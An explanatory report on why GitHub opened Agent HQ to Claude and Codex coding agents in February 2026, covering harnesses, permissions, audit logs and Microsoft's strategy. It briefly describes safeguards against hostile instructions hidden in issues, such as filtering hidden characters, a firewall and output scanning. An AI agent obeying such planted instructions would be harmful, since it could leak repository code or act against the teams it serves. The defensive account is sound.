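# Why GitHub opened Agent HQ to rival coding agents in February 2026

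## GitHub, Copilot and what was launched in February 2026

GitHub is a website where software developers store code, discuss changes to it and decide which to accept. It opened in 2008 and has belonged to Microsoft since 2018. GitHub also sells GitHub Copilot, a family of AI products that write and review code for subscribers. On 4 February 2026 GitHub let some of those subscribers hand programming tasks to two competing products: Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Subscribers could do this in GitHub or in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, without paying Anthropic or OpenAI separately. Copilot already included GitHub's own product for the same kind of task, and the two rivals were now listed beside it.

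### What teams keep on GitHub

Work on GitHub is organized into repositories, which hold a project's files and the history of changes to them. Git, the free program underneath, records that history and lets many people edit the same code at once. Each person works on a branch, a separate line of development, and later merges it into the main line. The programmer Linus Torvalds created Git, and anyone can use it without GitHub. GitHub mostly adds a place for people to discuss the work and make decisions.

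An issue is a recorded task or bug report, with comments and a field for the person assigned to it. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others review before anyone merges it. GitHub's documentation page *Pull requests* calls this the company's "key collaboration feature". One screen shows the description, the discussion, the successive versions of the change and the results of automated tests. Colleagues read the change, ask for corrections and approve it, and a team can make that approval compulsory. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, the common conditions for merging are that at least one other collaborator has approved and every required test has passed. GitHub disables the merge button until these conditions are met.

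Code and its history are fairly easy to move to another host, because a full copy of a Git repository contains both. Issues, review comments, permissions and automated checks are harder to move, which is a large part of why teams stay.

### From code completion to coding agents

Copilot began in 2021 as code completion. As a programmer typed, it suggested the rest of the line or the next few lines, which the programmer could accept or ignore. The suggestions came from a model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The first public version of Copilot used an OpenAI model, an early version of GPT-3 tuned for coding, according to GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot*. GitHub added a chat window in 2023.

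A coding agent combines a model with a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Without a harness, the model cannot open a file or run a test. *AIDev*, a study of agents' work on GitHub (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), lists the usual tools, which are for reading and writing files, building the program and running its tests, searching the code, and using version control. The model requests a file and the harness fetches it. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and returns any failures for the model to work from in its next attempt. An agent can complete a whole task this way and return the result later, whereas code completion needs a programmer at the keyboard for every line.

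Li and colleagues describe an example from a real project in which someone assigned an issue to Copilot's agent. The agent wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent made a further change and replied. This is the usual GitHub routine except that an agent wrote the code, so GitHub is a natural place for agents to deliver their work.

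Three of the product names have more than one meaning. Codex was the OpenAI model inside the first Copilot, and OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent. Claude is both Anthropic's family of models and an agent in GitHub's menus. Copilot is the subscription, the completion tool and GitHub's own agent. Much of the confusion about what GitHub launched in February 2026 comes from reading "Claude" as the model when GitHub meant the agent.

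### Who runs GitHub

Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for GitHub (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit*, 2025). When the purchase closed on 26 October 2018, Microsoft (2018) promised that GitHub would "operate independently, and remain an open platform". GitHub kept its own chief executive, at first Nat Friedman, who reported to the head of Microsoft's cloud and AI group, and from 2021 Thomas Dohmke.

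Copilot came under closer Microsoft control before the rest of GitHub did. On 13 January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, created a division called CoreAI – Platform and Tools and put Jay Parikh in charge. In *Introducing CoreAI*, Nadella (2025) told staff that the division would combine Microsoft's developer tools group with its AI platform teams and "build out GitHub Copilot".

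Dohmke announced his departure seven months later, on 11 August 2025. In a farewell post on GitHub's blog, he wrote that he wanted to found a company again, that he would stay through the end of 2025 to help with the transition, and that GitHub would continue as part of CoreAI. He said GitHub had more than 150 million developers and Copilot more than 20 million users. Microsoft did not replace him directly. Parikh instead divided oversight of GitHub among Microsoft executives, according to Axios, which saw the internal memos (*GitHub CEO to step down*, 2025). Julia Liuson, head of Microsoft's developer division, took over revenue, engineering and support. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, would report to Asha Sharma, a vice president on the AI platform side.

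*GitHub Universe 2025*, by the research firm Forrester (2025), described this as a "formal transition from individual subsidiary to part of Microsoft's CoreAI division". That wording can be slightly misleading, since GitHub is still a Microsoft subsidiary, but it lost its separate chief executive and, with that, most of its practical independence. The arrangement was still in place in October 2026, when Parikh set out GitHub's plans at its annual conference (Parikh, 2026, *GitHub Universe 2026*). *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reported that GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, now also leads developer marketing across Microsoft. *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative* (Kelly, 2026) reported, also in October, that Dohmke now competes with GitHub through his start-up, Entire, whose alternative has AI agents at its centre.

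GitHub was already under Microsoft's direct management when it opened Agent HQ to rival coding agents in February 2026, so Microsoft's interests belong in any explanation of that decision.

### The launch, from October 2025 to February 2026

GitHub announced Agent HQ, its system for running, tracking and governing coding agents from several companies, on 28 October 2025. The occasion was GitHub Universe, its annual conference in San Francisco, and the analysts who wrote Futurum Group's *GitHub Boldly Maps Out The Agentic Development Universe* treated it as the central announcement of the event. Daigle made the promise in GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025): "over the coming months", customers would get agents from five named companies, "and more", as part of a paid Copilot subscription. The five were:

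- Anthropic, with Claude
- OpenAI, with Codex
- Google, whose agent is Jules
- Cognition, the start-up behind an agent with the name Devin
- xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded

Daigle gave no date for any individual partner. Most of what GitHub showed that day was tooling for managing agents, including "mission control", a common interface for assigning work to agents and following their progress, and a control plane, the settings and logs an organisation uses to decide which agents may run and to see what they did. Codex was the only partner agent usable straight away. From that week, subscribers to Copilot Pro+, the top individual plan, could run it in VS Code Insiders, the early-release edition of the editor.

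Analysts were interested but not greatly impressed. RedMonk, a developer-focused analyst firm, saw no launch on the scale of the original Copilot. It judged in *GitHub in 2025* (2025) that the announcements improved GitHub's baseline capabilities more than its most advanced ones. Forrester's analysts talked to attendees and found that most plans for agents were still aspirational. One customer told them that "agentic is a trust fall". These impressions come from a single conference, but they suggest that GitHub was building ahead of much of its corporate demand.

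Fourteen weeks later, on 4 February 2026, Claude and Codex entered public preview, which let customers use them before GitHub considered them finished. They were available on Copilot Pro+ and on Copilot Enterprise, the top plan for organisations. Users could start an agent from the GitHub website, the mobile app or VS Code. According to GitHub's release note, they could also assign an issue to Claude, Codex, Copilot or all three from the menu that normally lists human colleagues, and each agent would respond with a draft pull request. Each session, meaning one run of an agent on one task, used one "premium request", the unit in which Copilot then counted advanced use. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator had to switch on the new agents before anyone could use them.

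The launch did not include agents from Google, Cognition or xAI. In GitHub's launch post, *Pick your agent*, Rodriguez wrote that GitHub was "actively working with partners" including those three, and again gave no date. Support for Copilot's command-line tool was also still to come.

On 26 February, about three weeks after adding Claude and Codex to the top Copilot plans, GitHub extended them on the same terms to Copilot Pro and Copilot Business, the cheaper plans for individuals and organisations. The control plane became generally available that day, but the two agents remained in preview.

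### What was new

By February 2026, Copilot customers had been able to choose rival models for more than a year. At Universe in October 2024, GitHub said it would add Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and two of OpenAI's o1 models to Copilot. Willison (2024), an independent developer who blogs about language models, called it the big announcement of that conference. But customers who picked Claude were changing the model inside GitHub's own product, whereas in February 2026 they could pick Anthropic's agent instead.

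Outside agents were also already in use on GitHub. Li and colleagues collected 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened by 1 August 2025, across 116,211 repositories. A smaller sample from the more popular repositories shows how the agents compared. The table takes its counts and starting points from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) and its account details from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).

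| Agent | Where a developer started it | Account that opened the pull request | Pull requests in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | API, code editor or terminal | The developer's own | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | An issue on GitHub | A bot account | 4,970 |
| Devin | Slack or a web page | A bot account | 4,827 |
| Cursor | API, code editor or terminal | The developer's own | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | API, code editor or terminal | The developer's own | 459 |

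GitHub's own agent opened about 15% of these pull requests. The shares are rough because the researchers identified agents by bot accounts, labels and traces in the record of each change, so they would have missed work without these marks. Agents that use a developer's own account, such as Claude Code, are the easiest to undercount. Even so, GitHub was already receiving a great deal of work from its competitors' agents six months before the launch.

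GitHub was receiving little beyond the results, though. For most of the agents in the table, the developer gave the instructions in another company's product and often paid that company too. The pull request then arrived on GitHub, in many cases under a human name, which makes even basic oversight hard to measure. In the same sample, only 24.2% of agent pull requests received a formal review, and 39.7% drew any review or comment from an account other than the author's. These low rates may partly reflect neglect, but where the developer's own account is the author, neither figure would include a careful check the developer made before merging.

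From 4 February 2026, Copilot subscribers could choose Claude or Codex from the same menu as Copilot, watch the session on GitHub, and correct the agent in pull request comments, with all usage counted against one subscription. This combination was new, although Pro+ subscribers had been able to use Codex in the test edition of VS Code since October. The launch changed where people started and supervised the agents and who billed for their use, but it did not make Claude or Codex better at programming.

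It is less clear how many people wanted to use several agents side by side. In the 2025 sample, only 8.3% of repositories had pull requests from two or more of the five agents. Developers may well have been trying one tool after another, the pattern RedMonk described, rather than using several together.

There are three main explanations for GitHub's decision, and they can overlap. GitHub presents the launch as a service to developers, who lose time and context when they move between separate AI tools. It may also have been a platform strategy. Forrester thought Microsoft was unifying its developer products around GitHub, and such a platform gains from hosting every agent, whoever built it. GitHub could equally have been defending Copilot, because developers were taking up a new favourite tool roughly every year, by RedMonk's estimate, and a customer who uses Claude through GitHub still pays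 for Copilot. The AI labs took part to reach more developers. In GitHub's launch post, Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI welcomed the "millions more developers" who could now use Codex where they already worked.

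## How Claude and Codex run inside GitHub

When a company on the Copilot Enterprise plan asks Claude to fix a bug filed as an issue in one of its repositories, Anthropic supplies the agent that writes the fix. GitHub supplies nearly everything else, including the machine, the permissions, the security checks and the record of what happened.

### Switching Claude on

An administrator has to enable Claude at two levels: the enterprise, which is the customer's top-level account, and each organisation, which is a group of people and repositories inside the enterprise. A company could therefore allow Claude in general but block it from the organisation that holds its payment code, for example. People on individual plans enable the agent in their own settings and, as GitHub explained at launch, choose which repositories it can access.

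Turning on Claude also installs a GitHub App, a separate identity that lets software act on repositories with its own permissions. Claude's app is named "anthropic code agent", and Codex's is named "openai code agent". According to GitHub, the customer's audit log shows what these apps do, but the customer's list of installed apps omits them, so an administrator who relied on that list to see which outside software can access the code would miss both.

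None of this governs agents that run on a developer's own computer in VS Code. Those have their own settings.

### From the issue to a draft pull request

A developer now opens the issue and assigns it to Claude. The developer could also have typed a request into the repository's Agents tab or mentioned Claude in a comment on an existing pull request. In each case, GitHub sets up a temporary machine through GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs such as tests.

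GitHub built this arrangement for Copilot's own agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, about nine months before Claude joined. According to GitHub's description at the time, quoted in TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*, the service boots a virtual machine, copies the repository onto it, sets up the environment and searches the codebase for the relevant parts. GitHub applies the same protections and limitations to third-party agents, so the rules for Copilot's agent are the best guide to what Claude can do on that machine.

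Claude can read the repository's code, history, issues and pull requests. It also gets the repository instructions, which are short notes explaining the team's conventions, such as how to run the tests. Another source is Copilot Memory, which stores details about the repository that Copilot worked out during earlier tasks. GitHub describes this memory as shared, so Claude may start with details that another agent found.

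Administrators can exclude sensitive files from Copilot, but according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the cloud agent ignores these exclusions and can read and change the files. If Claude has the same limitation, the company would have to keep sensitive files in a repository where the agents are turned off.

The limits on writing are tighter:

- A session can change only the repository in which it started.
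- It works on one branch and can open one pull request. It cannot push directly to the main branch.
- A firewall blocks connections to unauthorised hosts by default, so that code does not leak out by accident or through a malicious instruction.
- The agent cannot see the passwords and keys that the organisation keeps for its other automated jobs. It gets only those that someone has added to its own environment.
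- The session stops after 59 minutes. Customers can shorten this limit but cannot extend it, and GitHub advises them to divide long tasks into smaller ones.

The points about the firewall, the stored keys and the main branch come from GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's agents. Together, these limits confine most mistakes to one branch, which a person reviews before it is merged.

Once Claude has edited the code and run the tests, GitHub scans the new code before the agent finalises the pull request. CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, looks for security weaknesses. Secret scanning looks for passwords, keys and tokens that the agent has written into the code. A third check compares newly added outside packages with GitHub's database of security advisories, looking for malware and for vulnerabilities rated High or Critical. When a scan finds a problem, GitHub tries to fix it before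 the pull request is final. Customers do not need GitHub's separate Advanced Security licence for any of this.

These scans find known kinds of weakness, but they cannot show that Claude has fixed the bug. The project's tests and the person who reviews the change still have to check that.

### Review and the record that remains

Claude opens a draft pull request and asks the developer for a review. If the developer sees, for example, that the fix fails when a form is empty, they can describe the problem in a comment that mentions @claude. The agent then adds new changes to the same pull request.

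Copilot cloud agent responds only to people with write access to the repository, and GitHub filters hidden characters out of comments and issues. Anyone can file an issue on a public project, and both measures guard against a stranger hiding text in one that tells the agent to do something harmful.

A person with write access must also approve the project's automated workflows before they run on the agent's pull request. Dohmke presented this as an extra control on the systems that build and deploy software, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Heralds the Age of AI Agents at Build 2025* (2025). The team's usual merging rules then apply. A repository that accepts commits only from certain authors will block Copilot's agent entirely until an administrator makes an exception.

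The developer can watch a session's log while it runs, and administrators can see the session in the control plane alongside everyone else's. GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026) lists seven session states: queued, in progress, completed, failed, idle while waiting for the user, timed out and cancelled. Administrators can also filter sessions by repository and by the person who started them, and since February they have been able to filter for third-party agents.

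The session list covers only the last 24 hours. For older sessions, an administrator needs the audit log, which goes back 180 days according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. In our example, an entry would record that an agent created a pull request, which session it belonged to and who started that session. For its own agent, GitHub also signs every commit, names the human as co-author and links to the session log in the commit message. That link stays with the code, so someone who questions a line two years later can still look up how it got there. A partner agent should leave similar records if GitHub treats it like its own agent.

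This improves on 2025, when Claude Code's pull requests usually arrived under the developer's own name with no session log on GitHub. But it covers work in the cloud better than work on people's own computers. When the control plane became generally available, GitHub still listed fuller coverage of VS Code and the Copilot command line as future work. Administrators can now collect data from those programs through OpenTelemetry, a common open-source standard for monitoring software. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* warns that the optional settings, which are all off by default, can capture source code and prompts.

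### Claude the agent and Claude the model

The developer in this example chose the Claude agent. The menu for choosing a Claude model in Copilot looks similar, but that choice would have kept Copilot's harness. The table lists the main ways to use Claude through GitHub's products, including VS Code sessions and Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for scheduled or event-driven agent jobs.

| What the developer chooses | Harness | Where the tools run | Who provides the model |
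|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model in Copilot | Copilot's | The developer's machine or the cloud | Usually the Copilot subscription |
| The Claude agent on GitHub | Anthropic's | A temporary GitHub Actions machine | The Copilot subscription |
| The Claude agent in VS Code | Anthropic's | The developer's machine or a connected one | The Copilot subscription or the customer's own Anthropic account |
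| Claude Code in Agentic Workflows | Anthropic's | A GitHub Actions machine | The customer's own Anthropic account |

According to GitHub's *Anthropic Claude*, the Claude agent on GitHub uses the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A Claude model inside Copilot gets Microsoft's instructions and tools instead.

*The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes how the harness assembles a prompt before each request to the model, using standing instructions, the user's question, details of the project, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The harness also lists the tools the model may request, and checks each tool call before running it. If the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the early part with a summary. The agent's loop ends when the model stops requesting tools or the harness reaches a limit on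 tool calls.

Microsoft has to adjust this for each company's models. Kasper says Claude models edit a file with a tool that replaces one string of text with another, whereas GPT models use one that applies a patch. Google's Gemini models need reminders to call a tool instead of describing the call. Even Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 4.5 get different instructions. AI companies often give Microsoft early versions of a model so its engineers can make these changes before release.

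A developer who picks a Claude model in Copilot gets Anthropic's model following Microsoft's instructions. Picking the Claude agent also brings in Anthropic's instructions, tools and working loop. In VS Code, the agent uses Claude's own project configuration and permission modes too, which is convenient for teams that already have Claude Code settings.

It is harder to know how much better or worse the result will be. Kasper argues that the harness is the real product, and the engineer Osmani writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that what users experience "is dominated by what the harness does". That seems plausible, though Kasper is describing Microsoft's own harness, and neither piece tests the claim. Kasper does report results from 40 runs of eight combinations of model and reasoning setting on VSC-Bench, Microsoft's test suite for agents in VS Code, but those runs compare models within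 Microsoft's harness. A useful test for this choice would run the same Claude model on the same tasks in both harnesses, and neither company appears to have published one.

The naming has confused even people who promote the feature. A July 2026 blog post, *Anthropic Claude or Open AI Codex as coding agents for GitHub Copilot* (kurtsh, 2026), listed several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, as available "coding agents", but GitHub's third-party agents at that point were Claude and Codex. The post also recommended Tyler Leonhardt's session at Build 2026, Microsoft's developer conference, titled "Claude Is in Copilot. Here's What That Actually Means". It covered how the integration assembles context, which tools Claude has, and how picking Claude from the model menu differs from letting Copilot run. Microsoft's decision to hold a session on this suggests that many of its customers were unsure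 how the integration worked.

VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* now says that a Copilot session still uses the Copilot harness when the user selects a Claude model.

In April 2026 GitHub began letting users on its website choose which model the Claude and Codex agents run. Claude users could choose Sonnet or Opus, each in version 4.5 or 4.6, and Codex users could choose from three OpenAI models. Each agent could run only its maker's models, so users could not run Claude's harness on GPT-5.4. By June, Claude users could also choose Opus 4.7, and both agents offered an "Auto" setting, in which GitHub's software picks the model.

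An administrator who has approved the Claude agent may still need to decide separately whether to enable a particular Claude model. When GitHub added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot in November, it left the model off by default for business and enterprise customers (GitHub, 2026). The model also requires data retention by default.

### Running the agents from VS Code

At launch, VS Code offered three types of session. A local session was for quick, interactive help on the developer's machine. A cloud session sent the task to GitHub's machines, much as assigning an issue does. A background session ran unattended on the developer's machine, and only Copilot could use it.

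That menu had changed by December 2026, when developers chose between Copilot, Claude and Codex as harnesses and "Cloud" was a separate place to run a session. An older Copilot harness, confusingly named "Local", was still available, but Microsoft plans to remove it in February 2027. The Claude, Codex and newer Copilot harnesses can also work on local files. With all of these harnesses, the model usually runs on a remote server, even when the editing and testing happen on the developer's laptop.

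The cloud option has narrowed and, according to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*, now runs the Copilot harness even when the developer selects another company's model. To run Anthropic's agent on GitHub's machines, a developer would now do better to start from the issue, as in the example above.

Local sessions are also less isolated. VS Code can run a session in a Git worktree, a second working copy of the project, to keep the agent's edits separate from the developer's. But Microsoft warns that a worktree is not a security boundary. Commands the agent runs there can still reach the network and files elsewhere on the computer unless the developer turns on sandboxing. The same Claude agent can therefore be riskier on a laptop than on GitHub, where a cloud session starts with a disposable machine and a firewall.

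Moving a task between agents is more limited than Microsoft's marketing suggests. VS Code's *Use the agent harness and models you want* says users can switch harnesses mid-session and keep the conversation. According to the more detailed documentation, only sessions in the old Local harness can hand over a conversation this way, while Copilot, Claude and Codex sessions can only receive one. Unless Microsoft adds a replacement, this kind of switching will end when the Local harness is removed in February. An experimental feature allows chats with different harnesses in one session, but each chat starts a separate conversation.

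### The Agent Host and its protocol

In VS Code's original design, an agent ran inside the process that handles a window's extensions, so closing the window stopped the agent. This was tolerable during a two-minute edit but a nuisance when the task took an hour.

Microsoft built the Agent Host, a separate process that runs the harnesses and keeps their sessions. VS Code's *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (26 August 2026) explains that a session can now continue after its window closes. Several windows can show the same session, and the host can run on another machine while the developer connects from a laptop or a browser. The machine running the host still has to stay on.

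The same announcement introduced the Agent Host Protocol, an open set of rules for communication between the host and the programs that display sessions, called clients. If a developer starts a Claude session at a desk and later opens it in a browser, the browser first receives a snapshot of the current session. The host then sends it each change in order, such as a new message, a tool call or an edited file. If the connection drops, the browser gets the changes it missed or a fresh snapshot when it reconnects.

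The mathematics behind this is simple. Both the host and the clients use the same function, which takes the current state and one action and returns the next state:

new state = f(current state, action)

The function has no other inputs, so two clients that start from the same snapshot and apply the same actions in the same order must end up in the same state. A client can also show the effect of its own user's action before the host confirms it, then correct itself if the host's official sequence differs, for instance because someone acted on another screen a moment earlier. Microsoft's *What is the Agent Host Protocol?* lists this as one of four core requirements, along with synchronised state, loading data only when a client needs it, and letting newer clients connect to older hosts.

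The protocol standardises how programs follow and control a session. It covers conversations, terminals and sets of code changes. Each harness keeps its own loop, tools and special features, and an adapter in the host translates between the harness and the common format. VS Code's *Agent Host architecture* describes adapters for Copilot, Claude and Codex. The Codex adapter is still experimental, and all non-Copilot harnesses are off by default for companies that use certain centrally managed settings.

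Anyone can build on the protocol, which Microsoft released under the MIT licence. Microsoft offers client libraries in several languages, including TypeScript, Kotlin, Swift and Go. But the protocol may still change. Microsoft's *Specification Overview* labels it a working draft and says outside developers should not rely on backward compatibility yet.

At its October conference, GitHub showed that a developer could control an agent on a work computer from a phone, or start a cloud session in VS Code and continue it on GitHub's website or in a terminal. The same release made the Copilot harness the default for new VS Code sessions (GitHub, 2026). *Building the Agent Host Protocol for sessions that continue across devices* (Peet and Lourens, 2026), published on GitHub's blog on 17 November, describes the engineering behind the protocol. So far, much of the continuity between devices is for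 Copilot sessions. The protocol could extend it to Claude and Codex, depending on how much work Microsoft and its partners put into the adapters.

### Agentic Workflows: bringing one's own agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on 28 October 2026, is a second way to run coding agents on GitHub's machines, with different rules about who may take part. A team writes standing instructions rather than assigning issues, and the agent follows those instructions on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as a new bug report.

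A workflow begins as a text file. The top part sets when the workflow runs, what the agent may read and what it may produce, and the rest gives the agent instructions in ordinary language. GitHub's example is a daily report, in which the agent reviews the last day's activity and files an issue summarising it. A GitHub tool converts the file into a standard Actions workflow. Once the team adds both files to the repository, the workflow runs like any other automated job.

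The permissions work differently from those of an assigned agent. By default, the agent can only read the repository. To file the daily report, it submits the text as a proposed output. GitHub checks that the settings allow this kind of output and scans it for signs of an attack before a separate job creates the issue. The agent never holds the credentials to write directly, which is sensible for software that reads messages from strangers. However, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover jobs that a team adds itself or workflows to which it grants direct write permission.

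Agentic Workflows accept more agents than the issue menu does. GitHub's *AI Engines* lists five with built-in support: Copilot's command-line tool, Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Pi, an agent that can use models from several providers. Copilot is the default and has the most features. GitHub also publishes sample integrations for seven others, including Cursor and Aider, but does not support them. Google's agent Jules missed the February launch, but customers can use Gemini CLI, a different Google agent, in Agentic Workflows. Neither Devin nor any agent from xAI is on either list.

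The wider choice is possible partly because GitHub does not have to supply the models. A team that picks Claude Code must provide its own Anthropic credentials, and Anthropic bills it for the use. Codex and Gemini work the same way with OpenAI and Google. Copilot runs on the customer's Copilot plan, and so does Pi unless the team configures another provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can therefore offer their agents through Agentic Workflows and keep a direct relationship with the paying customer. Anthropic does not have that relationship when someone assigns an issue to Claude under a Copilot subscription.

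*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the system is open to every repository on github.com, including those on free plans. It had a technical preview in February and a public preview in June. The October release added stronger isolation for the agents and better support for companies that run jobs on their own machines. GitHub has published no adoption figures since then, so it is too early to tell whether teams prefer this system.

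### Giving one task to several agents

The developer with the bug could have assigned it to Claude, Codex and Copilot at once. GitHub suggests doing this "to compare approaches". The team would normally merge one of the three pull requests and close the others. Each session draws separately on the customer's allowance.

Assigning the same bug to three agents can improve the odds of a fix. If each has a 60% chance of success and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a vague bug report or a missing test is likely to cause problems for all three. Someone also has to work out which fix is right. Reviewing three plausible pull requests takes longer than reviewing one, and reviewers' time is often scarcer than agent capacity.

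GitHub has started to address the reviewing problem. Its October release included a preview feature in VS Code that runs several models and harnesses on the same task and shows the results side by side. A "Judge" model can recommend one, and the user can ask for a combined version. This should save time if the judge's recommendations are good, but they are weak evidence that the code works.

GitHub gave no figures with either feature to show that several agents produce better code than one, and no public study appears to have measured this for these three agents. A proper test would count reviewers' time as well as bugs fixed, and compare the result with running the best single agent three times.

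## GitHub's case: one place to run and govern every agent

Few developers will routinely give the same bug to three agents. More of them probably use different agents for different kinds of work, and GitHub's public case for Agent HQ is mainly about people who work that way. A developer's blog, slhck.info (2026), describes a typical setup from July 2026. It recommends Claude models for anything users will see and for reviewing plans and finished code, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an optional second reviewer. It also warns of "some practical friction in mixing the tools".

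### Why developers might want it

Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, complained of the same problem when he announced Agent HQ in October 2025. He wrote on GitHub's blog that AI tools too often meant "more context-switching, more babysitting, more subscriptions". Context here is the information an agent has gathered about a task, such as the details of the bug, the team's habits and the fixes it has already tried. A developer who moves from Claude to Codex in a separate program usually has to explain all this again.

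Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, made this the main theme of the February launch post. He argued that if agents work inside the repository, the discussion and proposed changes stay attached to the code, and nobody has to copy them between windows. He suggested giving agents different parts of a review. One could check whether a change ties parts of the program too closely together, another could look for unusual cases that break it, and a third could propose the smallest change that would work. People would then review the results as they would a colleague's work.

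That last point is probably GitHub's best. Whichever agent writes the code, someone has to decide whether to merge it, and teams on GitHub already make that decision in a pull request. Daigle said in June 2026, on Latent Space's podcast *GitHub's plan for Agents*, that a pull request is an attempt to "codify trust", because people accept a change partly on the word of a colleague they know. When one agent writes the code and another reviews it, it is less clear whom people are trusting. Daigle thought extra test results would be of limited help, since the problem is ultimately social.

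Other executives put the case more broadly. Jared Palmer had been a senior vice president at GitHub for ten days when he told the technology newsletter Sources, for its article *Microsoft's agent platform play*, that GitHub had to become "the platform for not just people, but also agents", which required "a very arms-wide-open ecosystem". Jay Parikh, who oversees GitHub at Microsoft, told Sources that developers needed choice and that GitHub should be "that place, that toolchain, that community".

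In Runtime's November 2025 interview *Microsoft's Jay Parikh*, Parikh said advanced engineers spend their time on the design and the intended result, hand the job to a team of agents, and use more agents to help check the work. His example was Singapore Airlines, which had planned 11 weeks for an app project and finished it in five with GitHub Copilot. About two months later, he said, the team had cleared its entire backlog. The example involves only Copilot, so it supports using agents more than it supports using agents from several companies.

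The argument about context is weaker than it first appears, because much of what an agent learns comes up in conversation with the developer and never reaches an issue or a pull request. Forrester's analysts similarly said after the October conference that issues don't give human developers the full picture and leave out relationships that agents may need. When GitHub extended the two agents to cheaper plans, it promised "shared history and context" across its website, mobile app and editor (GitHub, 2026). That helps someone who changes device, but it does not mean that Codex has access to everything the developer told Claude.

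Daigle also told Sources that developers should be able to use their GitHub context in a tool that runs "off GitHub's platform". This seems right, but it supports connecting outside agents to GitHub more than running them on GitHub, and many were already connected.

### Why companies might want it

The case is stronger for a large company, which cares more about knowing what all these agents are doing than about the minutes its developers lose. If one team uses Claude Code, another uses Codex and a third uses Cursor, the company may have three contracts, three sets of permissions and three incomplete records of what the agents did. GitHub offers a single policy, audit log and bill.

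The policy covers which agents and models employees may use. Partners' agents also work under the same built-in limits as GitHub's own, including an access token that Rodriguez described to VentureBeat (2025) as "very locked down". Standalone tools, by contrast, typically get broad permissions across whole repositories, according to VentureBeat. A security team could therefore review GitHub's limits once and apply its findings to every permitted agent, though a careful team would still ask how each supplier handles the company's code.

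The shared audit log is mainly useful when something goes wrong, because investigators have one place to look, whichever company built the agent.

Microsoft's *The OS for Intelligence* (2026), posted on its developer blog on launch day, overstated this argument by promising that Agent HQ "stops" shadow AI, the habit of pasting company code into chatbots that the employer does not manage. Agent HQ gives employees an approved alternative, which may well reduce the problem, but it cannot prevent them from using other chatbots.

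With a single bill, a company doesn't have to negotiate separately with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can easily try a new agent because it already has a contract with GitHub. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has compared the arrangement to cable television, with many suppliers in one package.

Microsoft also presented Agent HQ as protection against lock-in, since customers can change agents without rebuilding everything around them. Agent HQ does make customers less dependent on any one agent, but a company that keeps its agent policies, logs and billing on GitHub will find it harder to leave GitHub. How good that trade is depends partly on whether GitHub treats its rivals fairly, which a later section discusses.

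The same post gave figures from "early pilots": 75% shorter pull request cycles, standard tasks finished 55% faster, and 84% more successful builds. Microsoft did not say how many teams took part, what it compared them with, or which agents they used, so the figures don't help much in judging whether several agents under one system work better than a single agent.

### What buyers and analysts said

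At least one buyer was enthusiastic. Scott Gainous, vice president of engineering at the hiring-software company Hireology, said in TechTarget's *GitHub Agent HQ opens platform to third-party coding agents* that the plan was "right at the heart of what I'm trying to solve". His team had recently paused its use of Copilot after seeing how well Claude Code performed, and he thought Agent HQ "could very well swing us back". His comments support GitHub's explanation and the theory that GitHub was defending Copilot equally well.

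Analysts mostly liked the direction but doubted that customers were ready. Katie Norton of the research firm IDC told TechTarget that GitHub was presenting itself as the "coordination fabric" for people and agents. She also said that few organisations had worked out who would be accountable for agents' work or how to measure it. A company has to decide on its rules for agents before a control plane can enforce them.

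Jason Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, thought GitHub's enormous base of developers made the plan "very promising". But the partners were mostly AI companies trying to attract developers, and he wondered how GitHub would persuade business software companies such as SAP and Salesforce to join.

Mitch Ashley of Futurum Group believed GitHub wanted to be the "semi-neutral home" for agents, and that suppliers who stayed outside would find it hard to compete. Futurum discloses that it works or has worked for technology companies it writes about, which may bias its analysis. Still, "semi-neutral" is more accurate than the "neutral control plane" in Microsoft's February post, because GitHub sells its own agent.

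Some coverage of the February launch only repeated GitHub's argument about context switching, including IT Brief New Zealand's *GitHub adds Claude & Codex agents to unified AI hub* (2026), published the next day.

### What the owner of the platform gains

None of this explains why Microsoft would want to help its competitors' agents. The usual explanation relies on the idea of a complement, a product that makes another product more valuable. Petrol is a complement of cars because when petrol gets cheaper, driving costs less and more people want a car.

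Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, wrote the best-known statement of the strategy in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002): "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditise a product is to get several suppliers to offer versions so alike that they can compete only on price. According to *Laws of Tech*, which traces the idea's history, Spolsky probably took it from *Information Rules* (1999), a book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

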